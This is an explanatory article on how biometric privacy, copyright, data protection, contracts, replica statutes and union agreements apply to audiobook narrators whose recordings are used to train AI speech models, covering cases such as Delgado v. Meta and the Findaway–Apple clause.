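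The evidence about training data is somewhat better in the case against Meta. Meta's researchers wrote in their 2023 paper on Voicebox, one of the models in the lawsuit, that its English version had trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks. That doesn't establish that any of those recordings were Dorcus's or Nassif's. Volunteers have recorded thousands of hours of books for LibriVox and put the recordings in the public domain, so a developer can train on many audiobooks without using commercial ones. A LibriVox reader in Illinois would have no copyright claim, but she has not signed a biometric release.

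### Google's and Meta's replies

Google and Meta asked the judges to dismiss the cases in late July 2026. The compliance company Kaamel summarized their arguments in *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?* Google argues that finding a recording online doesn't mean Google used it, that natural-sounding speech doesn't show that anyone made a voiceprint, and that the plaintiffs don't claim anyone would recognize them in its AI voices. Meta likewise argues that the plaintiffs are speculating when they say their recordings were in its data.

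The companies' argument about missing evidence is legally sound but uncomfortable, since only they have the lists of what they trained on. If judges demand proof of use at the start, a developer can protect itself by publishing nothing about its data, but if they accept that a recording was publicly available as enough, anyone with a podcast could sue every speech company. Dorcus's books on Google Play seem to be stronger evidence than public availability but weaker than proof of use, since Google at least had the files. At this stage, the plaintiffs need only allege facts that make their version plausible.

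Google's argument that its AI voices don't recognizably resemble the speaker is weaker under BIPA than it would be in a right-of-publicity case. BIPA regulates collection, so a company that made a voiceprint to sort its training data would have needed a release even if no AI voice ever sounded like her. Google can still use the lack of resemblance as evidence that it never stored anything that could identify her.

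Neither judge had ruled on the motions when Kaamel wrote. On 8 June, Google also asked a court to dismiss a suit by independent musicians, who allege that the company took voiceprints from their singing to train a music model (Google, 2026).

In a lawsuit over faces used to train AI, Meta argued that the Illinois act doesn't apply to it because it has a financial services subsidiary, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. The act exempts certain financial institutions. If a court accepted that argument, it would probably protect Meta against the narrators too.

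The other defence is consent through terms of service. In September 2026 a judge dismissed a California man's voiceprint suit, brought under an anti-hacking law, because he had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he opened his account (Law360, *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*). Other people upload most of an audiobook narrator's work to platforms. YouTube added machine learning to its terms in September 2024, but those terms bind the person who uploads a video, not a narrator whose voice is in it. A narrator who posts samples on her own channel is in a weaker position because she has accepted the terms herself.

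### Delgado v. Meta

Before these suits, judges had to decide when analysing speech creates a voiceprint. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's*, a customer sued over an AI voice assistant at the chain's drive-throughs. The judge wrote in 2022 that pitch, volume or accent alone can't identify a person. He let the case continue because the customer alleged that the system combined such measurements to recognize returning customers.

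In *Delgado v. Meta*, a federal judge held that Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act covers data that could identify someone, even if nobody has used it for that, according to Biometric Update. Natalie Delgado, an Illinois Facebook user, sued in 2023, alleging that Meta had made a voiceprint from her dictated messages, voice recordings and audio calls on Messenger. Meta replied that owning patents on voiceprint technology doesn't mean using it, and that its privacy policy mentioned only voice recordings, according to MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'*. In February 2024, Judge Susan Illston in California let Delgado continue with her claims that Meta failed to give notice and obtain a release, and that it lacked the required retention policy.

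Later that year a federal appeals court decided *Zellmer v. Meta*, a case about "face signatures" that Facebook computed from photographs. Meta won because those signatures could not identify anyone. But the court also accepted that BIPA applies if a company could identify a person from the data, so both sides in Delgado's case claimed the decision supported them.

Meta and Delgado disagreed about what must be able to identify a speaker. Meta wanted to exclude any technology that might turn a recording into further data, which might then identify the speaker. Delgado wanted to know what Meta could do with her recordings using everything it had. In *Order Re: Discovery Dispute* (2025), Judge Illston made Meta answer Delgado's broader question and left the legal argument for later.

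Meta then asked Illston to decide the case without a trial. MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) reports that she refused in May 2026 and unsealed the decision in June. Delgado had evidence that Meta's systems could link recordings to accounts and match them to probable users. Illston held that this was enough for a trial, whether or not Meta had ever identified Delgado. She also rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint requires enrolment, in which a person gives a sample under their own name, as customers do for a bank's voice login. But she declined to "precisely delineate" when a recording becomes a voiceprint, as Barnes & Thornburg noted. In July she refused Meta permission to appeal immediately, according to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026).

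A broad reading of the decision would help Dorcus and Nassif considerably, because commercial audiobooks name the narrator and a large technology company could easily match the voice to the name. But on the broadest reading, Audible would hold voiceprints of every narrator whose audiobooks it sells, just because it has labelled recordings and could obtain software to compare them. The Illinois legislature is unlikely to have meant that. The other items on the act's list are scans or measurements of the body, so it makes more sense to require that the company computed something from the recording that could identify the speaker.

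Speaker embeddings would probably meet that narrower test, but ordinary model weights might not. Delgado also used Meta's services through her own account, so she doesn't have the narrators' problem of proving that the company had her recordings. Illston's decision does not bind the Illinois judges in the new cases.

### Who can sue over copying the recording

A developer that trains on an audiobook makes copies of it, at least while preparing the data. The freedom to imitate a recording doesn't excuse copying it. The remaining questions are who can object to the copying and whether fair use permits it.

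The publisher or author can usually sue, because they own the recording. The author may have a second claim for the text, since a recording of a novel is also a copy of the novel. A narrator who has kept no copyright can't sue for infringement herself, and she can't make her publisher sue. The publisher may prefer to sell the developer a licence.

US law also lets a "beneficial owner" of a copyright sue, and the usual example is an author who has transferred a copyright in return for royalties. A narrator who transferred her rights for a royalty share could try that argument, but one who took a flat fee per finished hour probably couldn't. Even with royalties, the argument would fail if the narrator's contract made the recording a valid work made for hire, because she would never have had a copyright to transfer.

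The main fair-use rulings on generative AI concern books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on books was fair use, though keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but mainly because the plaintiffs had produced no useful evidence of harm to their sales. He thought training would often be unlawful if it let a model flood the market with competing works. Alsup had rejected that argument, likening it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to competing books. Federal courts have rejected fair use in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, where a company copied a legal publisher's case summaries to build a rival search tool.

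Chhabria's argument fits audiobooks rather well, because synthetic and human-read editions are close substitutes. A publisher could try to show that cheap synthetic editions reduce sales of its human-read ones. A narrator's lost bookings would count for much less, because fair use concerns the market for the copyrighted recording rather than the market for her labour. A developer that bought its audiobooks is also in a better position than one that downloaded them from a pirate site or broke their copy protection.

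Narrators can also sue over broken copy protection, as they did in *Vacker v. Eleven Labs*, filed in federal court in Delaware in August 2024. The narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, together with two authors and a publishing company, alleged that ElevenLabs had used their audiobooks without permission and broken the digital locks on them. US law lets anyone injured by the breaking of such locks sue, whether or not they own the copyright. The narrators also said that two of ElevenLabs' stock voices, "Bella" and "Adam", sounded like them. This gave them publicity claims that a narrator would lack if their recordings helped train a base model but their voice could not be heard in its output. The parties settled on undisclosed terms before any court decided whether the training was lawful, so that question is still open for the 2026 plaintiffs against ElevenLabs.

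A 2019 EU copyright directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the rights holder has not opted out. The EU's AI Act treats this exception as relevant to training AI models. In the UK, performers have their own right to stop people copying recordings of their performances, although they can transfer it by contract.

### Data protection in Europe

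The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the version the UK kept after leaving the EU give narrators rights that don't depend on copyright. Both treat any information about an identifiable person as personal data. That includes an audiobook with the narrator's name on it, and it can include an uncredited recording if someone could realistically work out who is speaking.

Biometric data is a narrower category, covering data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms their unique identification. The strictest rules apply only if a company processes such data *for the purpose* of identifying people. They clearly cover a bank's voice login but usually won't cover ordinary base-model training, even if the developer could identify the speakers. On this point, European law is less strict than the BIPA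 test that Illston applied. Speaker embeddings are a borderline case, because a developer may compute them only to keep a synthetic voice consistent or may use them to find every clip of the same person.

A developer needs one of the GDPR's legal grounds to train on a narrator's recordings, even if they count only as ordinary personal data. Consent is the clearest ground, but it must be informed and specific, and the narrator can later withdraw it. The developer can rely on a contract only if the narrator herself is a party to it and the training is necessary to perform it, so a licence from her publisher isn't enough.

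That leaves legitimate interests, the ground most developers would choose for recordings they collected without asking. The developer must identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and weigh the interest against the speaker's. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, concluded in December 2024 that this was the only available ground for training generative models on data scraped from the web, given current practice. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in the same month that developers could rely on this ground in some cases, depending partly on whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way.

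Narrators' expectations count in their favour, especially for older work. A narrator who recorded a novel in 2015 could hardly have foreseen that it would help train a synthetic competitor. Developers must normally also tell people when they obtain those people's data from elsewhere. An exception applies when this would take disproportionate effort, which is easier to claim for a million unnamed voices than for a few thousand credited professionals.

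The Board also said that some trained models themselves contain personal data and so can't be anonymous, such as a model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice. A base model could be anonymous if the chance of getting anyone's personal data out of it is insignificant, which regulators have to judge case by case. If the model is anonymous, data protection law still covers the original collection and training, but generally not the model's later use.

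### The case for training without asking

Developers have good reasons for resisting a general duty to ask permission. A base model learns from a narrator much the same things a drama student could learn by listening to her, such as where English speakers pause and how their voices change at the end of a question. She didn't invent these habits, and nobody owns them. If no listener can recognize her in the output, the model doesn't exploit her reputation or make her seem to say things she never said. The law already lets a human performer study her audiobooks and compete with her for work, so developers can fairly ask why they should need permission to train a model that learns something less specific than an impression of her.

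The amount of data also makes individual permission difficult. If OmniVoice's developers had divided $10 million among the speakers in their 581,000 hours of data according to the length of their recordings, the narrator of a ten-hour novel would have earned about $172. Finding her and agreeing terms could easily cost more than that, and leaving her out would make almost no difference to the model. A strict consent rule might also favour the largest companies because a firm such as Google, unlike a university or small company, can change the terms that millions of people accept when they upload recordings.

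Such a rule could work against privacy. Many recordings contain unnamed speakers, including podcast guests and callers to radio programmes. To ask each of them for a release, a developer would first have to identify them, perhaps by comparing their voices with recordings of known people. This would create the kind of identifying data that the Illinois act is supposed to control. Someone who wants to stay anonymous may be better off if the developer never tries to identify them.

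Other people also benefit from the training. Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech model covers more than 1,100 languages, including many in which no commercial studio would record much speech. Better speech models help blind readers and people who have lost their voices, and they make audio editions affordable for more books. If every contributor had to agree first, speakers of small languages might wait longest, because developers would start with languages where recordings and signed releases were easiest to get.

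These arguments are stronger for large collections of ordinary speech than for commercial audiobooks. An audiobook narrator's name is in the catalogue, her publisher knows how to reach her, and a prolific narrator may have contributed thousands of hours. Ethovox's agreement with SAG-AFTRA shows that asking permission is practical, at least for a model built from professional performances. The comparison with a drama student also leaves out scale. A student who learns from Dorcus can take one booking at a time, but a speech model can narrate thousands of books at once, at a price no human narrator can match. This harms her even if nobody recognizes her voice, although a law about biometric identification is an awkward way to compensate her.

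## What narrators' contracts with publishers allow

Contracts can deal with AI more directly than biometric law, because a narrator can agree on terms with the publisher or author who hires her before she records anything. But many contracts don't mention AI. Coats (2026) reports in *Attorney Says Radio Contracts Have An AI Clone Problem* that an entertainment lawyer has warned that radio contracts rarely protect presenters from voice cloning. Audiobook contracts can have the same gap.

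If a contract doesn't mention AI, the narrator has less protection against the use of her recordings for training than against a replica of her voice. A publisher that owns the copyright in a recording can argue that it needs no further agreement from her to license it for base-model training. That argument would be harder to make for a voice replica, because she has separate rights in her voice.

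### Clauses that may permit training

Many narration contracts call the performance a "work made for hire", which makes the hirer the legal author and first owner of the copyright. Writer Beware's *Findaway Voices, Machine Learning, and the New Rights Frontier* (2023) reports that Findaway Voices, an audiobook distributor, used such an agreement for narrators hired through its marketplace. US law recognizes commissioned work as made for hire only in nine listed categories, which do not include sound recordings. Lawyers therefore tend to add a backup clause in which the narrator assigns her copyright to the publisher. Under either clause, the publisher may copy the recording and let others copy it, and it can claim that this includes copying for training.

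Contracts also commonly grant rights in all media "now known or later devised". The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), a US non-profit, calls these grants "New Exploitation Rights" in its *AI glossary of terms*. Publishers want them so that they don't have to renegotiate each time listeners move to a new format.

US courts have often had to decide whether an old contract covers a new format. In *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney* (1998), an appeals court held that a 1939 licence to use Stravinsky's music in the film *Fantasia* was broad enough to cover home video. In *Random House v. Rosetta Books* (2001), a judge found that the right to publish novels "in book form" probably did not include ebooks. Both cases concerned ways of delivering a work to an audience. Training a speech model doesn't deliver an audiobook to anyone, so a narrator can argue that the model isn't a medium. That argument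 is weaker if the contract also lets the publisher use the recording "for any purpose".

Most publishers also keep the right to transfer their contracts and recordings to another company. A narrator may record for a small audio publisher and find, ten years later, that a company developing speech models owns the files. A buyer normally takes over the contract's restrictions along with its rights, so a ban on training should still apply after a sale, though it is easier to enforce if someone has kept a copy of the contract.

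Changes to a distributor's terms can have a similar effect. The publisher accepts the new terms, often by clicking a button, and the narrator never sees them. If her contract lets the publisher sublicense the recording, accepting the terms may license it for a use neither of them had in mind when she recorded it.

### One novel under two contracts

Suppose a narrator without an agent records *The Salt Road*, an invented ten-hour novel, for $2,000. A broad contract might contain this clause:

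> Narrator's performance is a work made for hire. To the extent that it is not, Narrator assigns all rights in it to Publisher. Publisher and its successors, licensees and assigns may use it for any purpose, in all media and by all technologies now known or later devised, in perpetuity.

A narrow contract might instead have this one, which forbids training and allows one named use of a replica:

> Publisher may sell and stream the Recording only as an audiobook of *The Salt Road*. Publisher will not use the Recording, or let anyone else use it, to train or adapt a machine-learning model or to generate speech, whether or not Narrator is recognizable in the result. As the only exception, Publisher may make a replica of Narrator's voice to correct up to 200 words of this audiobook. Publisher must get Narrator's approval for each correction and then delete the replica. Publisher will impose the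 same limits on anyone it supplies with the Recording.

| What happens later | Broad contract | Narrow contract |
|---|---|---|
| A new streaming service wants the audiobook | Allowed | Allowed |
| A developer wants the recording for a base model | Probably allowed as far as copyright goes | Forbidden |
| The publisher wants to fix a mispronounced name with a replica | Unclear, because the clause never mentions her voice | Allowed if she approves the correction |
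| The publisher wants a replica to read the sequel | Unclear, and possibly unenforceable in California and New York | Forbidden |
| A developer wants to blend her voice with others until nobody can recognize it | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| Another company buys the publisher | The buyer gets the same broad rights | The buyer takes over the limits too |

Even under the broad contract, a developer might still need a biometric release or a legal ground under the GDPR.

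The narrow contract would be a nuisance for the publisher, which would have to read every distributor's terms, and every update to them, to make sure none of them licensed the recording for training. A small publisher might reasonably prefer to hire someone else. But a simple ban on "AI" would be worse for both sides, because it could rule out noise-reduction software and automatic proofreading, and the parties would still have to argue about what counts as AI.

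### Findaway Voices and Apple

The disputed clause in Findaway's distribution agreement let Apple use audiobook files "for machine learning training and models". *Findaway Voices “Stealing” Rights From Authors and Narrators* (Barnum, 2023) reprints the clause in full. It prohibited Apple from passing on the audiobooks in breach of the distribution agreement, for example by giving them away free. The clause did not distinguish between a base model and a replica of one narrator, and rights holders received no payment for the licence.

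Most people who accepted the agreement seem to have missed the clause, which was near the end under the heading "Program Policies". Commenters on Writer Beware's article traced it back to 2019. One had read the body of the contract several times without noticing the clause, because it was in an appendix about hate speech.

Only the rights holder could revoke the licence. Narrators hired through Findaway's marketplace had signed an agreement that didn't mention machine learning, while those hired directly by an author had no agreement with Findaway. In a widely shared video, the narrator Laura Horowitz objected that Spotify, which bought Findaway in 2022, was selling rights to her voice "without my consent and without compensating me". AppleInsider's *Audiobook narrators complain Apple may have used them to train AI voices* quotes another narrator, Andy Garcia-Ruse, who disliked having her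 voice used "to train something for which the purpose is to take our place".

Opting out was not simple for authors either. The clause let them revoke the licence by sending notice, but Findaway at first replied only that it had passed their requests to Apple. One author pointed out that the licence took effect as soon as she accepted the agreement, so Apple could use her files before it received her revocation. She also worried that accepting an updated agreement would grant the licence again. Larger publishers could get better terms. Tantor, an audiobook publisher, told one of its authors that its separate agreement with Findaway did not include the clause.

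SAG-AFTRA met Findaway in February 2023. The union held that companies could use performers' voices only to distribute the audiobooks the performers had agreed to narrate. It also told Findaway that permission for machine learning was a mandatory subject of collective bargaining, so a clause obtaining that permission from an author or publisher was unenforceable until the union had negotiated terms. This argument rests on labour law, so it would offer little protection to a narrator working without a union contract.

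Findaway and Apple agreed to a halt that covered all the files Apple had received since the practice began. SAG-AFTRA's announcement did not mention payment for past use, deletion of files or retraining of models. The union said it would bargain over future use and wanted safe storage, limits on use and appropriate pay, according to MusicTech's *Apple and Findaway hit pause on training machines with audiobooks*.

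Findaway didn't remove the clause. An author who uploaded an audiobook in March found it still in the agreement, and it was still there after an update in May. When another author asked for a contract without it, Findaway answered that its contract was "not negotiable" but that all its audiobooks were opted out of Apple's programme. She asked why the clause was still there and got no reply. A commenter also found it in the agreement in July. The halt may well have been genuine, but it depended on what the companies had told the union, and anyone who accepted those terms still formally granted Apple a licence.

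### How publishers use AI narration

Large publishers tend to present AI narration as a way to produce audiobooks that would not otherwise exist. HarperCollins has an agreement with ElevenLabs to produce audiobooks of selected older series from the "deep backlist" of its foreign-language business. HarperCollins also promised to keep putting time and money into productions led by voice actors, according to Publishers Lunch.

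Hachette Audio has become more open to AI narration. Anthony Goff, then its publisher, said in Publishers Weekly's *AI influence on audiobooks grows as does controversy* (2022) that he did not expect AI to replace human readers. His successor, Ana Maria Allessi, later said the company was at the "very early stages" of testing and that many authors had asked how Hachette could support them in using AI voices, according to Publishers Weekly's *The audiobook business learns to embrace AI*. Narrators therefore can't assume that authors will object on their behalf.

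The German publisher argon hörbuch began selling AI-narrated versions of literary classics on 10 November 2026, each condensed to 30 minutes. The first three titles include Heinrich Mann's *Professor Unrat*. The publisher hopes they will lead listeners to its unabridged recordings by human narrators. It calls the series an experiment and might extend it to editions in plain language. According to *argon startet KI-Experiment longstoryshort um Klassiker der Backlist zu bewerben* (2026), its editors check the texts, and it promises to label each title as an AI production on the cover, in the product description and in the spoken introduction. In *Klassiker in 30 Minuten* (2026), published within a week, Tischer explained how to make such an audiobook at home with a prompt, ElevenLabs and a cover.

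The publisher argon also promises to use only licensed ElevenLabs voices. That should mean someone with the necessary rights agreed to the use of each voice listeners hear. But narrators cannot tell from this promise whose recordings trained the base model that generates those voices.

Some publishers reject AI narration. Troubador (2026) uses only professional narrators and actors, and Echo Point Books says synthetic narration is incompatible with its values (*Echo Point's Stance on AI Narration*). At the 2026 London Book Fair, Tom Weldon of Penguin Random House said his company was committed to protecting intellectual property, according to *AI and audiobooks* (2026). This may not reassure narrators much, since the intellectual property in an audiobook usually belongs to the publisher or author. A publisher could also keep a promise to go on hiring narrators and still license their old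 recordings for training, unless their contracts prevented it.

Translation could bring these contracts into dispute sooner. Audible has announced plans to translate audiobooks from English into Spanish, French, Italian and German while keeping the original narrator's voice, according to Publishers Weekly's *Audible expands catalog with AI narration and translation services* (2025). A publisher might think a contract granting rights "in all languages" already covers these voice replicas, but a narrator who signed it probably expected another narrator to read the German edition.

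The Frankfurt Book Fair's white paper of September 2026 gives a wider view, though only about 31 of its 85 respondents worked for publishers. Cox reports that publishers mainly use AI to streamline their work, produce more backlist titles, offer more languages and accents, and reduce costs in developing markets. Vendors may promise savings of 85–95%, but respondents reported 20–50% in their second and third years of using AI. The white paper suggests many had used it in only one or two stages of production. Fifteen per cent kept to human-only production, some because clients required it.

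In the same study, 86% said that voice quality and transparency about rights influenced their choice of AI vendor. Since the figure combines the two, it doesn't show how many would reject a good voice if the rights to it were unclear. Limits set by literary agents, publishers and authors made up half the barriers to wider use. Narrators were not among these groups, which suggests that authors' contracts may currently restrict AI narration more than narrators' contracts do.

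### The Authors Guild and NAVA clauses

Authors and narrators have separate model clauses. The Authors Guild, a US writers' organization, had added a ban on AI training to its model book contract by March 2023 because publishers and platforms were adding data-mining terms. NAVA publishes a rider, a short document that a voice actor attaches to a client's contract.

The Authors Guild's current *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses* reserve all generative AI rights to the author unless the contract expressly grants them. An optional clause lists AI uses that the publisher may license to others and suggests how to split the income from each. The author would get 80–90% of a fee for training and 50% of a fee for AI summaries of the book. She can also insist on approving each deal, with at least 15 business days' notice of its terms. A separate audiobook clause requires her written consent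 to AI narration but lets the publisher use AI for corrections.

These clauses may protect narrators by accident. A publisher with no right to license the text for training can't safely license the audiobook either, because the recording reproduces the text. But the author can give permission at any time, and the suggested split of training income gives the narrator nothing. The audiobook clause also doesn't specify whose voice an approved AI edition would use.

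Under NAVA's *Artificial Intelligence Rider* (2026), the client agrees not to use a performer's recordings for AI training or to imitate her voice, and not to sell or transfer them for those purposes without her knowledge and consent. The client must also make good-faith efforts to keep the files secure. The rider forbids blended voices made with her data even if nobody could recognize her in them, a protection publicity law would probably not give her.

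The rider might not fully cover a clause like Findaway's. Its ban on passing files to others covers only selling them or transferring ownership, but an author who accepts such terms licenses the recording. Another paragraph stops the client from making AI agreements "on behalf of Talent", but the author would be signing for herself. The narrator would have to rely mainly on the general ban on using the recording for AI training, and argue that licensing it to Apple counts as using it. Adding the word "license" to the ban on transfers would remove the doubt. Under the current wording, a narrator who won that argument would have a claim against the author, who is probably the least wealthy party involved.

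Unlike the Authors Guild's clauses, NAVA's rider suggests no prices. It works best for a narrator who wants to refuse AI use, while one willing to sell a particular use has to negotiate it separately. In the instructions to an earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence Rider* (2024), NAVA told actors that the rider was not a "take it or leave it" document and that clients might want to change it. It advises non-union actors to add the rider themselves or through an agent. NAVA's *Synthetic/AI Voices* advises union actors who find terms such as "digital double" or "machine learning" in a SAG-AFTRA contract to take the job and report the wording to the union.

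An author who hires a narrator directly could use the Authors Guild's clauses in her contract with her publisher and accept NAVA's rider in her contract with the narrator. The two organizations have invited members to a joint discussion about working together on AI, *Copyright & AI* (2026).

### Laws against vague replica clauses

California and New York let performers escape some replica clauses that they have already signed. California's law began as a bill called AB 2602 and is now *Labor Code section 927*. It makes a clause unenforceable only if three conditions are all met:

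- The clause allows a digital replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms clearly stated in a signed document, nor a union whose collective agreement expressly covers replicas.

A clause can therefore bind a narrator if it is specific or if the narrator had a lawyer, even when only one of these is true. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *AB 2602* (2024), wrote that more specific clauses would also be unenforceable unless the performer had representation. But the bill it was analysing made a clause unenforceable only if all the conditions were met, and the law does the same.

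The committee had in mind clauses such as one allowing use of a performer's voice, "actual or simulated", by all technologies "now known or hereafter developed, throughout the universe and in perpetuity". The broad contract for *The Salt Road* is similar. If its publisher used a replica to read the sequel, the narrator could point out that the contract did not describe that use and that she had no lawyer or union. The law covers replica performances recorded since 1 January 2025, even if the contract is older.

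The publisher could point out that the law excuses a missing description if the use is consistent with the contract and with the "fundamental character" of the original recording. That exception would probably cover correcting a mispronounced name but not narrating a different book. The publisher could also argue that it would never have paid a human to read the sequel, so the replica did not replace work the narrator would otherwise have done. Publishers already say that the backlist titles they release as AI editions would not otherwise have been recorded. If courts accepted this argument, the law would do little to protect narrators on the titles for which publishers are most likely to use AI.

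New York's law, *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025), has nearly the same conditions, although a misplaced "not" makes the one about lawyers unclear. Its definition of a replica is narrower in one respect, because the copy must be so close that a layperson could not readily tell it from the real voice. California requires only a highly realistic copy that people can readily identify as the person's voice. A slightly robotic copy that the narrator's listeners still recognized might therefore not qualify in New York.

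Neither law covers the training of base models. When introduced in February 2024, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2602* (2024) also covered clauses allowing the use of someone's voice "to train a generative artificial intelligence system". Legislators had removed that wording by the April committee hearing, and the final law applies only to new performances by a replica. It could stop the publisher of *The Salt Road* from relying on its contract to have a replica of the narrator read the sequel, but not from licensing the recording to a developer whose model never sounds like her.

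Section 927 provides no damages, even when a replica clause is unenforceable. The publisher can no longer use the narrator's agreement as a defence, but to win damages she would need another claim, such as one under publicity law. The rest of her contract stays in force, including any promise to work exclusively for that publisher.

### Consent on a child's behalf

A performer may have no real chance to refuse a clause, even if it is specific and a lawyer has approved it. More than 900 people signed an open letter about child voice actors in the UK that the Agents of Young Performers Association published in June 2026. Knapp (2026), in *UK Agents Condemn AI Clauses in Contracts for Child Voice Actors*, reports the association's complaint that a major studio was refusing to remove an AI clause from contracts for a long-running animated series, which is based on an international children's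 franchise the studio owns.

The children are too young to understand what the clause might lead to, so adults have to decide for them. Parents may judge this decision poorly, because the part is available now and the child wants it, while any harm from a replica may come years later. Parents also know that the studio can offer the part to another child. The association argues that a child's voice should not become "a permanent commercial asset" before the child can decide.

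The studio may understandably want the clause because children's voices change, and a replica could keep a character sounding the same for as long as the series runs. But the studio could also keep using the performer's childhood voice long after she has become an adult, when she might have refused. If the permission expired when she turned 18 unless she renewed it herself, the studio could use the replica until then without her parents' decision becoming permanent.

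Adult narrators can face similar pressure when a publisher makes an AI clause a condition of the job. Under US contract law, being short of work is not normally enough to undo an agreement. European and UK data protection law is stricter where a company relies on consent, because the consent must be freely given. One factor is whether the company made a contract conditional on data use that the contract didn't need. Recording a cartoon episode or narrating a novel does not require training a model on the performer's voice. A company that wants to rely on consent would therefore be safer offering the AI terms separately and hiring the performer even if they refuse those terms.

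## What union agreements require

A union can refuse an AI clause on behalf of everyone who works under its contracts, which is hard for a narrator to do alone when she needs the next booking. Since 2023, SAG-AFTRA has negotiated AI terms for film, television, video games, advertising and music, and it has signed agreements with three companies that make synthetic voices: Replica Studios, Narrativ and Ethovox. SAG-AFTRA also represents audiobook narrators, but it does not appear to have published any AI terms for their work.

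### How an agreement binds a company

A company that signs a SAG-AFTRA contract recognizes the union as the representative of the performers it hires and agrees to minimum terms for all of them. Under SAG-AFTRA's *Ethovox Foundational Voice Model Agreement*, for example, the terms automatically become part of each performer's employment contract, and no performer can waive them or accept less. This makes a union contract stronger than NAVA's rider. A client who dislikes the rider can hire an actor who doesn't ask for it, but a company with a union contract would owe the next actor the same terms.

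In the interview *NAVA Founders and Voice Actors Tim Friedlander and Carin Gilfry* (Butera, 2025), Gilfry explained that SAG-AFTRA's protection depends on whether the job is under a union contract. She said an actor who has never joined the union is protected on a union job, while a member on a non-union job is not.

SAG-AFTRA's Global Rule One forbids members to work for an employer without a union contract in any field the union covers. In March 2023, the union clarified how the rule applies to replicas. A member may not let a producer use a replica of her voice in a commercial, for example, unless the producer makes the commercial under the union's contract.

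Long before AI narration, SAG-AFTRA put pressure on audiobook producers by telling its members not to work for them. It did this to BeeAudio in November 2012 and lifted the ban when the company signed a contract affecting more than 200 narrators. SAG-AFTRA's *Cancelled Do Not Work Notice eAudio* records a similar outcome with a New York producer of children's audiobooks.

Union pressure works only on a company that needs performers to record for it. A speech developer that has already downloaded thousands of audiobooks doesn't, so the union has no work to withhold. A union contract also doesn't bind an author who hires a narrator privately and never signs one. US law gives the right to bargain collectively to employees but not to independent contractors, and many narrators with home studios are contractors. Ethovox's agreement treats its performers as employees and all payments to them as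 wages.

### What is known about audiobook contracts

SAG-AFTRA negotiates with audiobook producers one at a time, so AI terms could differ from company to company. BeeAudio was the 27th producer to sign since 2008, and SAG-AFTRA's *Audiobook Narrators Gather New York* describes signatories ranging from Audible and Blackstone to small family studios. The union's voiceover page lists eleven rate sheets for other work, including dubbing, video games and commercials, but for audiobooks it gives only contact details for two staff members. Some contracts may well contain AI terms that only members and the companies can see.

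The most informative public statement is a February 2023 message to members about Findaway and Apple from Jane Love, the union's national director for audiobooks. In the text that Writer Beware reprinted, she said the union was still negotiating "the right contract for use of synthetic voices in audiobooks". She assured narrators that Audible and ACX had granted no AI rights to anyone, though confidentiality prevented her from saying more. ACX had told an author who asked that its agreements were confidential. Love's assurance came before Audible offered replicas of professional narrators, so it is weak evidence of current practice.

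The union's film and television members went on strike in July 2023, partly over AI. Audiobook narrators kept working because their contracts were separate, Publishers Lunch reported at the time. The AI terms that ended the strike covered film and television, so narrators did not automatically benefit from them.

The music industry's AI terms are about singers, tracks and albums. Producers do report audiobook earnings under "Sound Recordings", according to SAG-AFTRA Health Plan's *Audiobook Production Types*, but that category is for calculating health contributions and does not establish that the music terms also cover narrators.

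A union narrator whose contract doesn't mention AI would have to rely mainly on the union's argument to Findaway that AI rights are a mandatory subject of bargaining. US labour law requires a company to negotiate such subjects with the union in good faith instead of getting individual performers to agree. This duty is weaker than a right to refuse, since an employer can often impose its final offer once talks reach a genuine deadlock. The duty also applies only to employers, and Apple did not employ the narrators whose files it received.

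Enforcement depends partly on performers reading their contracts. The union strikes out AI wording retroactively, according to NAVA, but only if somebody reports it.

### The Ethovox agreement

Cissy Jones, a video game voice actor, founded Ethovox to build a base model entirely from recordings of people who had consented. The union announced its agreement with the company on 28 October 2024. The agreement shows in some detail what a performers' union would accept for this kind of training.

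SAG-AFTRA's agreement with Ethovox covers a "foundational voice model" trained on large volumes of anonymized files. The model's speech must not retain any individual's recognizable characteristics, including sound, tone, rhythm and cadence. Ethovox does not intend the public to use the model directly, but it can license the model to other companies. SAG-AFTRA describes such a model as the base developers use to make replicas.

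The definition fits a model that speaks only in neutral voices. It is harder to apply to a model capable of zero-shot cloning, because anyone with a short clip of a contributor could make the model speak recognizably like her. She could argue that such a model is no longer a foundational voice model and that she never agreed to contribute to it. Ethovox could answer that the clip, not the model, supplied her voice. The agreement's main text neither requires Ethovox to block attempts to clone contributors nor limits whose voices licensees can copy. Either provision would make the agreement clearer.

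Consent works differently for new and existing recordings. A performer who records specifically for the model agrees that the recording can be used in it for as long as Ethovox uses the model, in return for a session fee and a share of revenue. The main text does not require a separate consent form, presumably because performers know what the session is for. To use an existing recording from any source, Ethovox must get express written consent from the performer, or from the estate if the performer has died, and pay at least a session fee.

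That rule could restore a choice that the narrator of the invented novel *The Salt Road* gave up in her broad contract. If Ethovox wanted the recording, she could refuse even if the publisher gave permission. The agreement's definition of a performer covers people who speak, act or sing as talent, and it does not mention union membership.

Ethovox must negotiate terms with SAG-AFTRA before using the recordings for any other purpose. A contributor's private agreement would not be enough to let the company turn a training session into a replica of her voice, which might inconvenience her if she wanted to sell one. For child performers, Ethovox must notify the union and negotiate additional terms.

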